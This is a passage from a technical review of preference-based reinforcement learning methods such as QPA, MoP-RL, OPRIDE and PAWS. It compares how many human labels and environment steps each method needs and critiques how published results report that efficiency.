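| REED, Apple | Cheetah | 50 | 500,000 | 0.70, averaged over training | Error-free |
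| SEER | Cheetah | 100 | — | 96% of "the best performance" | Error-free |
| STAR | Cheetah | 100 | — | Return of 714 | Error-free |
| PEBBLE, Apple | Sweep Into | 10,000 | 1 million | 0.28, averaged over training | Error-free |
| STAR | Sweep Into | 4,000 | — | 81% success | Error-free |

The 1,400 labels listed for PEBBLE on Cheetah are only an upper limit on what it needs, and in the Apple re-run it got most of the way with 500. The listed counts therefore don't show that SEER needs only a fourteenth as many labels. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of labels. The STAR tests did this, and PEBBLE reached 0.70 of SAC's score on the locomotion tasks while STAR reached 0.88.

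The missing step counts matter too, because a method might do well with 100 labels only if it trains longer. SEER's settings include 1 million training steps, but those settings may apply only to its puzzle and building tasks.

As of the 2025 results, STAR has the strongest evidence for learning from 100 to a few thousand correct labels, but that evidence comes only from comparisons with PEBBLE, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net. Its online tests leave out RUNE, REED and QPA, a method that directs queries towards the agent's current behaviour. The Apple tests came before SEER and STAR. The published scores therefore don't show whether REED or STAR makes better use of a label. The two might work well together, since REED changes how the reward model represents behaviour, while STAR mainly limits how extreme the reward model's and critic's estimates can become.

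### "Samples" and percentages

Metcalf and colleagues use "sample-efficient" in the title of their paper on REED and claim an order-of-magnitude improvement, but by samples they mean preference labels. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, the phrase would suggest that REED needs a tenth as many environment steps, which they do not claim.

Bai and colleagues report that SEER overtook PEBBLE's average performance on a building task with "30% of the total samples", and conclude that it greatly reduces the feedback required. Both methods had a budget of 1,000 labels on that task, so the samples are probably environment steps. If so, the result shows that SEER learned in fewer steps, not that it needed fewer labels. The STAR abstract reports improved feedback efficiency and "34.8% higher performance". This percentage is the rise in average score from Meta-Reward-Net's 0.698 to STAR's 0.941 with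 the same labels, not a reduction in the number of labels needed.

Reporting labels as a share of the agent's experience can be even more misleading, because taking more steps lowers the share even when the number of labels stays the same. Suppose a slow learner needs 2,000 labels on pairs of 50-step segments and 10 million steps, while a faster one needs 1,000 such labels and 1 million steps. The labeled segments amount to 2% of the slow learner's experience and 10% of the faster learner's, although the faster learner needs half the labels and a tenth of the steps.

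The share can even be misleading, because the teacher may see some steps several times. On Sweep Into, a teacher that labels 20,000 pairs of 25-step segments sees 1 million steps, as many as the agent takes in the whole run. The share would be 100%, although the teacher would never see some of the agent's steps.

### A fairer test

A sound comparison would measure each method under several label budgets and several step budgets. The scores in this grid are invented:

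| Labels | 500,000 steps | 1 million steps | 4 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | A 0.45, B 0.25 | A 0.50, B 0.50 | A 0.50, B 0.91 |
| 1,000 | A 0.80, B 0.40 | A 0.91, B 0.65 | A 0.92, B 0.93 |
| 5,000 | A 0.85, B 0.45 | A 0.94, B 0.70 | A 0.95, B 0.95 |

Method A needs 1,000 labels and 1 million steps to reach a score of 0.9, while method B needs only 200 labels but 4 million steps. A would look better in a study that stopped at 1 million steps, and B in one that compared scores at convergence. With results for the full grid of label and step counts, a reader can choose between the methods based on whether labels or steps are harder to obtain.

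Smaller differences between methods can be detected with more runs. In the Apple table, scores typically vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2. With five runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.13, so gaps smaller than about 0.25 could easily be chance. With ten runs, that threshold falls to about 0.18. Many of the gaps in the Apple table are smaller than this, including all those on Sweep Into with 2,500 labels. STAR's plots can make its results look more certain than they are, because the shading shows a 78% confidence interval over five runs instead of the usual 95%.

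A comparison should include at least one simulated teacher that makes mistakes, since the method that performs best with perfect labels may not be the best when some are wrong. If the teacher can skip queries, the study should count the skipped ones too, because a person would still have to watch those clips.

Studies should also state their query schedule and how many labels each run actually used. For locomotion, Metcalf and colleagues split every budget into ten sessions. A budget of 50 on Walker therefore means five labels every 20,000 steps, and the labels run out after about 200,000 steps whatever the budget. For Button Press, they list 50 labels every 5,000 steps under a budget of 10,000 labels. If PEBBLE ran for the same 500,000 steps as SAC, it would have had only about 100 sessions and used about 5,000 labels, half its budget.

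Tuning can use far more labels than the final runs. For Preference PPO on the manipulation tasks, Lee and colleagues chose among four intervals between sessions and five session sizes, which makes 20 combinations. Trying each one once with 10,000 labels would take 200,000 labels. A simulated teacher can supply these without human effort, but a person answering every four seconds would need about 220 hours. Researchers who want to predict how much human feedback a method needs should either fix these settings in advance or count the labels used to choose them.

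## Query-policy alignment: when labels on old behaviour are wasted

SURF, REED and STAR try to get more out of a label after the person has given it. Disagreement sampling instead tries to save labels by choosing better clips to ask about, but it often works little better than picking pairs at random. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute this to what they call query-policy misalignment. A replay buffer holds a lot of behaviour that the agent has since abandoned, so drawing queries from it uses labels on clips that have little to do with what the agent is currently learning.

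This problem weakens the case for off-policy learning. Keeping old experience saves environment steps, but it also makes it easy to request labels on behaviour the policy no longer produces. An on-policy learner that discards its old clips along with its old steps can only request labels on its current behaviour.

### Accurate in the wrong place

Suppose that a robot's buffer holds 200 trajectories, each the record of one episode. In the first 190 the robot mostly crawled, and in the last ten it walked. Two hypothetical reward models, A and B, pick the better of two crawling clips or two walking clips this often:

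| Behaviour | Share of the buffer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling (old) | 95% | 92% | 55% |
| Walking (current) | 5% | 52% | 90% |
| Whole buffer | 100% | 90% | 57% |

Model A does far better in a test on the whole buffer. But the robot now has to choose between slightly different ways of walking, and on those choices A is little better than guessing. If each right choice raises the robot's score by one point and each wrong choice lowers it by one, 100 choices would raise the score by an average of 4 points under A and 80 under B.

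Model B has a weakness too, because PEBBLE's relabelling would use it to score all the old crawling steps, and some of those scores would be too high. The critic might then overrate crawling and lead the policy back to it. This can correct itself only while labels are still coming in, because crawling becomes current behaviour again and the next queries will cover it.

Hu and colleagues demonstrated the misalignment on a small navigation task. The agent starts at (1, 1) and has to reach (10, 10) as quickly as possible. It can move at most one unit along each axis per step, so the best route takes nine steps. They ran PEBBLE with only eight labels, each on a pair of five-step segments. Both random selection and disagreement sampling tended to pick segments from places the current policy was unlikely to visit. The agent learned the task much better when only recent segments were used for the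 labels.

They found the same pattern on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run. The actions in PEBBLE's queried segments had a low probability under the current policy. Restricting the queries to recent behaviour raised that probability, as expected, because a nearly identical policy had produced the segments. The agents' returns also rose considerably, which is better evidence that the restriction helps.

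The restricted version also picked its pairs at random instead of by disagreement, so this test changed two things. But Lee and colleagues had found that disagreement sampling gave no extra gain on Walker and Cheetah, so the recency of the clips probably explains most of the improvement.

### How QPA works

Hu and colleagues built their method, QPA (query-policy alignment), on PEBBLE. It changes three things.

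First, the program draws its queries at random from a short list of the latest trajectories, usually the last ten. It needs only one reward model, since it doesn't measure disagreement. The stored trajectories are slightly out of date, but using them requires no extra steps. Running the current policy afresh before every labelling session would be most exact, but if a trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, ten new ones per session would add 100,000 steps over ten sessions.

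Second, SAC draws half of each training batch from the whole replay buffer and half from the recent trajectories, a method called hybrid experience replay. With 200 stored trajectories of equal length and a batch of 1,024 steps, ordinary sampling would include about 51 steps from the latest ten trajectories. Hybrid replay would include about 538, with 512 from the recent half and 26 from the general half. The critic therefore trains much more on the behaviour that the reward model scores most accurately, while still using older data. Once the labels run out, QPA goes back to ordinary sampling.

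Third, the program cuts each labelled pair of 50-step segments into 20 pairs of clips, 35 to 45 steps long, and gives each pair the original label. SURF does something similar but makes one shortened pair at a time. The copied labels are sometimes wrong. If the person rejected a segment because the robot stumbled in its last ten steps, a clip may leave out the stumble and still be labelled the worse one.

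The researchers support the focus on current behaviour with a bound on the critic's error:

average error in estimated value ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the average error of the reward model on the steps the current policy takes, and α is the average error the critic adds when it learns from those predicted rewards. Dividing by 1 − γ reflects how small reward errors add up over many steps, as they do in PEBBLE. Errors on behaviour the policy never shows don't appear in the bound, so labels that correct only those errors would not lower it.

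The bound applies to the critic's value estimates for the policy's current behaviour. Improving the policy also requires comparing its usual actions with ones it rarely takes, and the reward model may be wrong about the rare ones. Hu and colleagues present the bound only as an intuitive explanation.

### Nine tasks with few labels

The main experiments covered six locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and three manipulation tasks from Meta-World. An error-free simulated teacher answered the queries, and every method received the same number of labels on the same schedule. The table gives average final returns over five runs, or success rates for the last three tasks. The last column shows results for SAC trained on the true reward.

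| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker-walk | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Walker-run | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
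| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Door-unlock | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Drawer-open | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Door-open | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA has the highest average of the three preference-based methods in every row and in four other tested combinations of task and budget. On Walker-walk, it did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE with 150. On Quadruped-run, it scored 404 with 600 labels, about the same as PEBBLE with 1,000. These comparisons suggest that QPA needed 40% to 60% fewer labels than PEBBLE to reach the same return. The saving over SURF is smaller. On Walker-walk, SURF did slightly better with 150 labels than QPA with 100.

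Several of the individual differences could be chance. Judging by the reported spread, QPA's lead over PEBBLE is more than four standard errors on Walker-walk with 100 labels, less than one on Quadruped-walk, and about a quarter of one on each of the three manipulation tasks. The results support QPA because they consistently favour it, but the manipulation results alone would not.

PEBBLE drew its queries from the last 100 trajectories, so the comparison also isn't quite between recent clips and the whole buffer. On Walker-walk, with feedback sessions every 20,000 steps and trajectories of 1,000 steps, those 100 trajectories cover all the data up to step 100,000 but only the latest half by step 200,000. On Door-open, QPA drew on the last 60 trajectories instead of the last ten, so its queries differed much less from PEBBLE's, which may be one reason the scores are so close.

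QPA still performs poorly when it has too few labels. On Humanoid-stand, where the agent has to make a simulated human body stand up, it scored only 79 with 5,000 labels, compared with 467 with 10,000. PEBBLE and SURF did even worse.

On the two Quadruped tasks, QPA learned faster than SAC with the true reward early in training, then stopped improving when the labels ended after about 300,000 steps. When the researchers allowed more labels and spread them over the whole run, QPA often learned faster than SAC, and on Quadruped-run it also reached higher scores. They suggest, much as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, that the learned reward contains some information about future rewards. The stall would also be expected if the reward model is accurate mainly around recent behaviour, because the policy keeps changing after the last query. A method like QPA may therefore depend more than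 others on getting some labels late in training.

### Which parts matter

Hu and colleagues added QPA's parts to PEBBLE one at a time. Queries about recent behaviour improved the final results, and combining them with hybrid replay was essential to QPA's performance. Hybrid replay alone helped slightly on some tasks. The shortened clips usually helped, but making 100 from each label was not reliably better than making 20.

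The researchers also varied the share of each training batch that came from recent trajectories. Performance fell when the whole batch came from the general buffer, but batches with 80% recent trajectories worked about as well as batches with 50%. The older data therefore did little harm as long as the agent also trained heavily on recent data.

Performance on the locomotion tasks declined when the program drew 20% or 50% of its queries from the whole replay buffer, which includes older clips, and the rest from recent behaviour. This is the most direct evidence against asking about old behaviour, because the method was otherwise unchanged.

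Adding recent queries to Meta-Reward-Net also helped, so the benefit isn't specific to PEBBLE. QPA did better than the original Meta-Reward-Net on most tasks.

### Two separate choices about data

An experimenter chooses which experience to train the policy on and which to show the person. "On-policy" and "off-policy" describe only the first choice, but studies often change both at once. The table shows all four combinations.

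| | Person judges recent behaviour | Person also judges older behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trains only on recent steps | Preference PPO, if it discards old clips | The 2017 variant with labels only from the start of training |
| Policy also trains on old steps | QPA | PEBBLE |

The steps used to train the critic and the clips shown in queries can be chosen differently. An old step can still help train the critic once its reward is updated. A query takes human effort and gives information only about the clips it shows, so it matters more that those clips are relevant to the policy's next decisions.

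Hu and colleagues note that on-policy methods naturally avoid misalignment but need far more steps. They list Preference PPO among their baselines, but its final scores are missing from their table, so the table can't show how much of PPO's disadvantage in labels would disappear if every method used queries about recent clips. PEBBLE and QPA are both off-policy and use the same optimiser, yet they can differ widely in how many labels they need, so a poor result for PEBBLE doesn't necessarily reflect a weakness of off-policy learning.

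*PrefPI* (2026) makes the same separation without a reward model. It starts from a pretrained generative policy, a model that produces whole trajectories. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of trajectories, and the person picks the best few. One branch of the model trains on the chosen trajectories, and another preserves variety by training on data accumulated over the rounds. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, then combines the two branches by favouring behaviour that is more common among the chosen trajectories than in the accumulated data.

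In the usual form of this guidance, the new probability of a trajectory τ is roughly proportional to

p(τ) × [p(τ | chosen) / p(τ)]ʷ

where w sets the strength. Suppose that a long stride makes up 5% of the general data and 20% of the chosen trajectories. With w = 2, its weight is 0.05 × 4² = 0.80, and the weight of everything else is 0.95 × (0.80 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.67. The long stride would then make up about 54% of the next round. Repeated rounds can in this way lead to behaviour that was very unlikely at the start, although the person only ever judges what the current policy does.

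Label counts for such a method can't be compared directly with QPA's. Picking the best 5 of 20 trajectories is one decision that implies 75 pairwise preferences (5 × 15), but the person has to watch all 20.

### When recent clips are too alike

A shorter list of trajectories keeps the queries closer to the current policy but also makes the clips more similar. Hu and colleagues tried lists of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories. The list of 50 gave no improvement on Quadruped-run, and the list of 5 was not always better than the list of 10. They suggest that paired clips from a very short list are so similar that comparing them gives little information.

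People also find similar clips harder to judge. An error-free simulated teacher still labels such pairs correctly, so tests that use one may overstate how well recent queries would work with people.

The researchers ran one test with people, on Cheetah-run. Two labellers gave 100 answers, and QPA again learned more from them than PEBBLE did. But the labellers could skip pairs they found hard to compare, and the 100 answers don't include skipped pairs. If QPA's clips were more alike, its labellers may have watched and skipped more pairs, so the saving in human time could be smaller than the saving in labels.

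*PB²* (2025) gets more varied clips by training several policies at once. One of them, the anchor, only tries to maximise the learned reward. The others also earn a bonus for behaving recognisably differently. A separate network, the discriminator, guesses from a state which policy visited it, and policy i receives

bonus = log q(i | s) − log p(i)

where q(i | s) is the discriminator's probability for the right policy and p(i) is the probability of guessing it without seeing the state. With four equally common policies, the bonus is 1.28 if the discriminator is 90% sure and zero if it can't tell them apart. The program then draws queries from the recent trajectories of every policy, so the clips can be both recent and easy to distinguish. This approach also held up well when the simulated teacher mislabelled similar segments.

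The variety may require more steps, four times as many if each of four policies takes as many as a single agent would. That would be a reasonable trade in a cheap simulator, but not on the robot at $5 an hour.

### Better behaviour that the policy has not found

Recent queries can also miss good behaviour. If every recent clip shows the Walker on one leg, the labeller cannot indicate that two legs would be better.

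Hu and colleagues reply that searching old experience is a poor remedy because it finds good behaviour only by chance and uses labels on everything else it finds. They would have the policy search for good behaviour instead. SAC's bonus for random actions makes the agent try new things, which the next queries can then cover. QPA performed worse when they removed the bonus.

The argument is convincing for behaviour that the agent has never shown, since the buffer doesn't contain it. It is weaker if the agent abandoned good behaviour because an early reward model undervalued it. The buffer would still contain those steps, but QPA would not use them in queries again unless the policy returned to them. Drawing some queries from the whole buffer hurt performance in the locomotion tests, but those tasks reward partial progress, so an agent can usually improve by small changes. On a task where the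 agent has to get worse before it gets better, a few queries about older behaviour might be worth the labels they use.

*SENIOR* (2025) changes what the agent explores. It estimates how common a state is in the preference data and in the agent's experience, and gives a bonus that rises with the ratio of the first to the second. A state with a density of 0.20 in the preference data has a ratio of 10 if its density in the agent's experience is 0.02, but 0.5 if that density is 0.40. The bonus leads the agent to visit states that people seem to favour but that it has rarely reached, and fades as training goes on. This could bring back good behaviour that the agent abandoned, if a person had already judged clips of it, but it helps less in finding behaviour that no clip has shown.

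### Exploring just outside the current policy

The next update usually moves the policy slightly beyond its current behaviour, so the reward model has to be reliable there too. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that existing methods neglect this. They found that reward models were reliable on behaviour similar to the labelled clips but less so on the unfamiliar trajectories produced by exploration. Reward errors on behaviour close to the current policy do the most damage, because they directly misguide the next update.

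In proximal policy exploration (PPE), the agent explores more in rarely sampled regions near its current policy. PPE then mixes familiar and unfamiliar trajectories in its queries, so the labels cover a wider range of behaviour without losing accuracy where the policy already acts.

The walking robot shows why this could help. Model B was right on 90% of choices between current gaits. Suppose it is right on only 50% of choices about new gaits just beyond them, while another model, C, is right on 80% of choices about current gaits and 75% about new ones. If half of the policy's choices concern new gaits, B gets 70% of all choices right and C gets 77.5%, so C is the better guide even though it is worse on current gaits. If only a tenth of the choices concern new gaits, B is better, by 86% to 79.5%. The best mixture of queries therefore depends on how quickly the policy is changing.

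*Proximal policy exploration* (PPE) first appeared in *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which paired exploration near the policy with policy-aligned queries. The 2025 version deliberately includes unfamiliar trajectories as well. Zhu and colleagues report that it used both labels and steps more efficiently than their baselines on continuous control tasks. Some of its queries cover behaviour outside the current policy's usual range, as did the whole-buffer queries that QPA did worse with in tests. But PPE explores close to the current policy, in regions the policy may soon reach, while much of an old buffer shows behaviour the policy has abandoned.

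Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) agree in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that queries about outdated behaviour waste labels. Their method, PoLiCER, selects clips by how likely the current policy is to produce the behaviour shown. This is a more direct test than age, because an old clip can still show what the robot does today, while a recent one can show a random movement that it will hardly ever repeat.

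They also found that when training relies on such queries alone, the guidance becomes too local, the reward model overfits the early labels, and the estimated values become too high. PoLiCER addresses this by selectively resetting the reward model and critic, using the critic's outputs to decide when. If the program keeps its labels and replay buffer, it can retrain both networks after a reset without new labels or environment steps, though this takes extra computing.

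## MoP-RL and offline methods: replacing interaction with a learned model or stored data

QPA and PoLiCER learn while the agent interacts with its environment. Other methods do most of their learning without that interaction. Some learn a model of how the environment responds to actions and use the model to plan, while others learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Both kinds still need preference labels and depend on environment steps that an agent took earlier.

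### Planning inside a learned model

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) presents MoP-RL, which first trains a dynamics model, a network that predicts how the state changes after an action. PEBBLE has no such model and learns its policy directly from experience. MoP-RL's agent gathers data for the dynamics model without any labels, either by acting at random or, on harder tasks, by earning a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

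MoP-RL then uses the dynamics model to choose each action:

1. The planner samples many sequences of actions.
2. The dynamics model predicts the states that each sequence would lead to. Each predicted state serves as the starting point for the next prediction.
3. The reward model adds up the predicted rewards, with a bonus for unfamiliar states.
4. The planner keeps the best sequences and samples new ones around them, for several rounds.
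5. The agent takes the first action of the resulting plan, observes the state it actually reaches, and plans again.

The planner also supplies the clips for the queries. Early rounds contain poor plans and later rounds better ones, so pairs of clips drawn from all rounds vary in quality. An ensemble of reward models selects the pairs whose answers should be most informative. The teacher compares predicted behaviour, so a robot never has to carry out a dangerous plan to get it labelled.

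REED, the method in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, makes similar predictions, but mainly to save labels.

### Fewer rollouts, after many others

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE on three simulated tasks. In two of them, an agent crosses a maze, seeing either its coordinates or an image. In the third, a robot arm scratches an itch on a person's arm without pressing too hard. The simulated teacher made no mistakes and skipped pairs that were nearly equal. Both methods received the same number of labels on each task. Liu and colleagues counted rollouts, or complete attempts at a task, instead of environment steps.

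| Task and labels | Method | Rollouts before labelling | Rollouts during training | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze from coordinates, 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 350 | 100% success |
| Maze from coordinates, 60 | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 1,030 | 100% success |
| Maze from images, 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 8,300 | 0% success |
| Maze from images, 1,000 | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 | 25% success |
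| Itch scratching, 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 250 | Reward of −46.1 |
| Itch scratching, 80 | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | 2,508 | Reward of −26.9 |

Once it had a dynamics model, MoP-RL needed far fewer rollouts than PEBBLE. But counting the preliminary rollouts used to train that model, it used about three times as many as PEBBLE on the coordinate maze and ten times as many on the itch task, where it also got a better result. Liu and colleagues' results tables for these two tasks omit the preliminary rollouts, which makes MoP-RL look more sample-efficient than it was. MoP-RL used fewer rollouts in total only on the image maze. PEBBLE never solved that maze, but Liu and colleagues had adapted PEBBLE to images themselves.

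The preliminary rollouts can still be worthwhile if many people use the same robot, because the dynamics model does not depend on anyone's preferences. On the coordinate maze, teaching n users would take 1,000 + 30n rollouts with MoP-RL and 150 + 200n with PEBBLE, if PEBBLE also reused its exploration data. MoP-RL would use fewer rollouts from the sixth user onwards on the maze, and from the 26th on the itch task.

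Both methods had the same label budget, so these results don't show that MoP-RL needs fewer labels. MoP-RL can also start from a few imperfect demonstrations. It trains a policy to imitate them, runs that policy inside the dynamics model with different amounts of random action, and labels the noisier runs as worse. With two demonstrations, the agent solved the coordinate maze after 18 rollouts instead of 30. With ten, success on the image maze rose from 25% to 68.8%. The label counts leave out the human time spent on demonstrations, and each success rate comes from only 16 test runs.

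### When the model is wrong

Small errors in a dynamics model can grow quickly because each prediction builds on the last. Suppose that the model adds an error of 0.01 at every step, and that the dynamics magnify any existing error by 10% per step. After H steps, the error is

0.01 × (1.1ᴴ − 1) / 0.1

which is 0.16 after 10 steps and 1.64 after 30. In a maze with corridors one unit wide, the longer prediction could end on the wrong side of a wall.

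The planner makes this worse by searching for the plan with the highest predicted reward. If the model wrongly predicts that the agent can cut through a corner, plans that use this shortcut will score best. Replanning after every action starts from the agent's actual position but does not correct the model, so the agent may keep pushing against the same wall. In the published procedure, MoP-RL trains the dynamics model before preference learning starts and does not update it afterward.

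Prediction errors can also make queries less useful. A person may correctly compare two predicted clips that show something impossible, but the label then improves the reward model only for states that can never occur. If the reward model also takes the action as an input, as it did on the itch task, it can learn to reward an action for an outcome the action does not produce. With images, a blurred prediction could also lead the person to choose the wrong clip.

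More labels would not necessarily reveal errors in the dynamics model. If the model underestimates how hard the robot arm presses, the predicted clips show a gentle scratch and the person approves, but the real arm presses too hard. The behaviour is wrong even though the person's answers are all right and the reward model may be right too. An occasional query about a real rollout would expose the error. Liu and colleagues did not measure how accurate their dynamics models were or how model errors affected the labels.

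### Ten labels on a fixed dataset

Offline preference learning involves no new interaction with the environment. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* describes the standard setting, in which the learner has a fixed collection of trajectories without rewards and people label pairs of segments from it. Most methods fit a reward model to the labels, use it to assign a reward to every stored step, and train a policy on the resulting data. For a given dataset, the number of labels is the only data requirement that varies.

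SAC works badly with only stored data because the agent can't correct an overestimated value by trying the action. Offline algorithms such as implicit Q-learning (IQL) therefore learn values only from actions in the data.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, try to make each query on such a dataset as useful as possible. OPRIDE trains two reward models and a value function for each, V₁ and V₂, which estimate long-run reward. It then asks about the pair of segments with the largest value of

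| [V₁(τ₁) − V₁(τ₂)] − [V₂(τ₁) − V₂(τ₂)] |

Consider two invented pairs:

| Pair | V₁ of each segment | V₂ of each segment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 and 3 | 4 and 7 | 5 − (−3) = 8 |
| B | 9 and 8 | 5 and 4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The value functions rank the two segments in pair A differently, so the answer will contradict one of them. For pair B, they assign different values to each segment but give the same gap between the two, so the answer would add little.

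Yang and colleagues compare values instead of rewards because some uncertainty about rewards has no effect on the best policy. Suppose two actions end the episode with uncertain rewards between −1 and 1, while two others lead to states with high long-run reward. A rule based on reward disagreement would select the first two for a query, although a good policy would choose neither.

OPRIDE also guards against overestimated values when it trains the final policy. For the 30% of steps in each training batch on which the value estimates vary most, it lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7. An estimated next-state value of 5.0 then contributes 3.5 to the critic's target instead of 4.95, so the policy is less likely to rely on a high value that may be wrong. Negative values would have the opposite effect, with a contribution of −4.95 rising to −3.5, but Yang and colleagues assume rewards between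 0 and 1.

Every method received ten labels per task, and policies were scored on a scale where 100 roughly matches an expert. Over the ten Meta-World tasks in the main comparison, OPRIDE averaged 67.3. The paper prints 65.3, but its own rows average 67.3. Information Directed Reward Learning, another method that chooses informative queries, averaged 57.0. OPRL, which queries pairs on which its reward models disagree, averaged 30.4. On six tasks in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, OPRIDE's lead over Information Directed Reward Learning was much smaller, 56.8 to 52.8.

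The choice of queries mattered a lot on some tasks. On Sweep, OPRIDE scored 78.5, while random queries with the same discounting gave 28.7 and disagreement-based queries 18.2. On Reach, all three scored between 83 and 88.

Ten labels were not always enough. On Hammer, the score rose from 50.3 with 10 labels to 75.9 with 20, and then only to 79.9 with 100. Ten answers take 40 seconds at four seconds each, but OPRIDE retrains its models after every answer, so a person would have to wait between queries. A full run, including training the final policy, takes about an hour on one graphics card.

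The labels on Meta-World also came from a simulated teacher. Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE on five Atari games using labels from 15 people, who each made 50 comparisons per game. It scored higher than the other methods on all five games, but with that many comparisons, the results don't show that ten human labels are enough.

### From 50 labels to 500

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, compare several offline methods with 50 and 500 labels. Their own method, PAWS, avoids scoring individual steps, since a label doesn't show which steps made a segment better. It learns a score A(τ) for the whole segment τ and trains the policy to imitate the stored actions. Every action in a segment gets the same weight,

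w = exp(A(τ) / λ)

As λ increases, the policy goes from imitating only the few best segments to imitating good and bad segments almost equally. Taranovic and colleagues set λ so that about 10% of the segments effectively contribute to training on Meta-World and 30% on the locomotion tasks.

The next table shows average success over ten Meta-World tasks and average returns on four locomotion tasks. Each cell gives the result with 50 labels and then with 500. Behaviour cloning imitates the stored actions and, in its standard form, ignores the labels. P-IQL and Preference Transformer learn a reward model from the labels and then use it to train a policy, while CPL and IPL do not use a separate reward model.

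| Method | Meta-World (%) | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 46.2 → 57.3 | 546 → 593 | 1,019 → 1,085 | 456 → 401 | 167 → 266 |
| P-IQL | 48.9 → 70.7 | 567 → 847 | 1,029 → 1,031 | 397 → 571 | 116 → 947 |
| CPL | 42.9 → 67.6 | 508 → 563 | 998 → 950 | 391 → 398 | 119 → 446 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 → 73.5 | 505 → 784 | 945 → 968 | 500 → 552 | 150 → 726 |
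| IPL | 45.7 → 59.8 | 384 → 634 | 690 → 1,118 | 436 → 385 | 160 → 251 |
| PAWS (Transformer) | 51.6 → 78.2 | 685 → 850 | 1,063 → 1,483 | 484 → 563 | 208 → 997 |
| PAWS (simpler network) | 50.8 → 78.3 | 707 → 882 | 810 → 1,450 | 512 → 637 | 235 → 1,023 |

PAWS gains about 27 percentage points on Meta-World when the number of labelled pairs rises from 50 to 500. The extra 450 labels would take a person half an hour and cost $7.50. Behaviour cloning also gains 11 points, probably because 500 pairs contain ten times as many stored segments as 50 pairs, so the comparison changes the amount of data as well as the number of labels.

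The lead over behaviour cloning better shows what the labels contribute. The Transformer version of PAWS leads by 5 points with 50 labels and by 21 with 500. With 50 labels, CPL and IPL do slightly worse than behaviour cloning on average, and PAWS does worse on some tasks. On Peg Insert Side, for example, the Transformer version succeeds 24% of the time with 50 labels, compared with 33% for behaviour cloning. With 500 labels, the figures are 81% and 48%.

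The extra labels improve PAWS more than fourfold on Walker2d but by only about 16% to 24% on Hopper. On HalfCheetah with 50 labels, the version of PAWS with the simpler network scores 810, below behaviour cloning's 1,019. This contradicts Taranovic and colleagues' claim that both versions beat every baseline on all four locomotion tasks with either budget.

Ten people also gave 50 labels each on two of the Meta-World tasks. On Door Open, the simpler version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time with these labels, compared with 65% with simulated ones. But behaviour cloning also rose, from 48% to 74%, so the result doesn't mean that human labels were better. A change in the stored data or in the testing could explain both increases.

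### The price of stored data

Offline methods need no new environment steps, but an agent or a person had to take the stored ones. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories for each Meta-World task, or 500,000 steps if each trajectory lasted 500. Collecting them on the hypothetical robot, at $5 an hour and ten steps a second, would take 14 hours and cost $69, while ten labels cost 17 cents. The same steps would cost 25 cents in the cheap simulator.

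How much of this to count depends on why the data exist. If a robot recorded its movements while doing other work, reusing them adds almost nothing to the total. If ten projects share a dataset, each can reasonably count a tenth of it. But data collected for a single task belong in that task's total, just like the steps of an online run.

Even offline, steps and labels can be closely linked. Segments in the PAWS data last 64 steps, so each new pair can add 128 stored steps. On the hypothetical robot, those steps would cost about 1.8 cents, roughly the same as the label.

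The work needed to produce the policies that collected the data also matters. Taranovic and colleagues trained SAC on the true reward and saved four versions of the policy, from poor to good. Yang and colleagues started from a program written to solve each task. Fifty of their trajectories came from that program with added noise, and the other 950 came from a version that acted at random 80% of the time. Someone who needs preference learning because nobody can write down the reward could not train SAC that way and might not have a working program either. They would need another source of data, such as recordings of people operating the robot.

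Data quality affects how much the labels can achieve. Yang and colleagues' error bound for OPRIDE has one term that shrinks with the size N of the dataset and another that shrinks with the number of labels K. Without logarithmic factors, it has the form

shortfall ≤ a / √N + b / √K

where a is larger if the data cover the best policy poorly. Suppose that the first term is 0.3 and the second is 0.4 with ten labels. Forty labels would halve the second term and reduce the bound from 0.7 to 0.5, but no number of labels would bring it below 0.3. (When the queries also have to come from the stored data, the bound has a further term that more labels don't reduce.)

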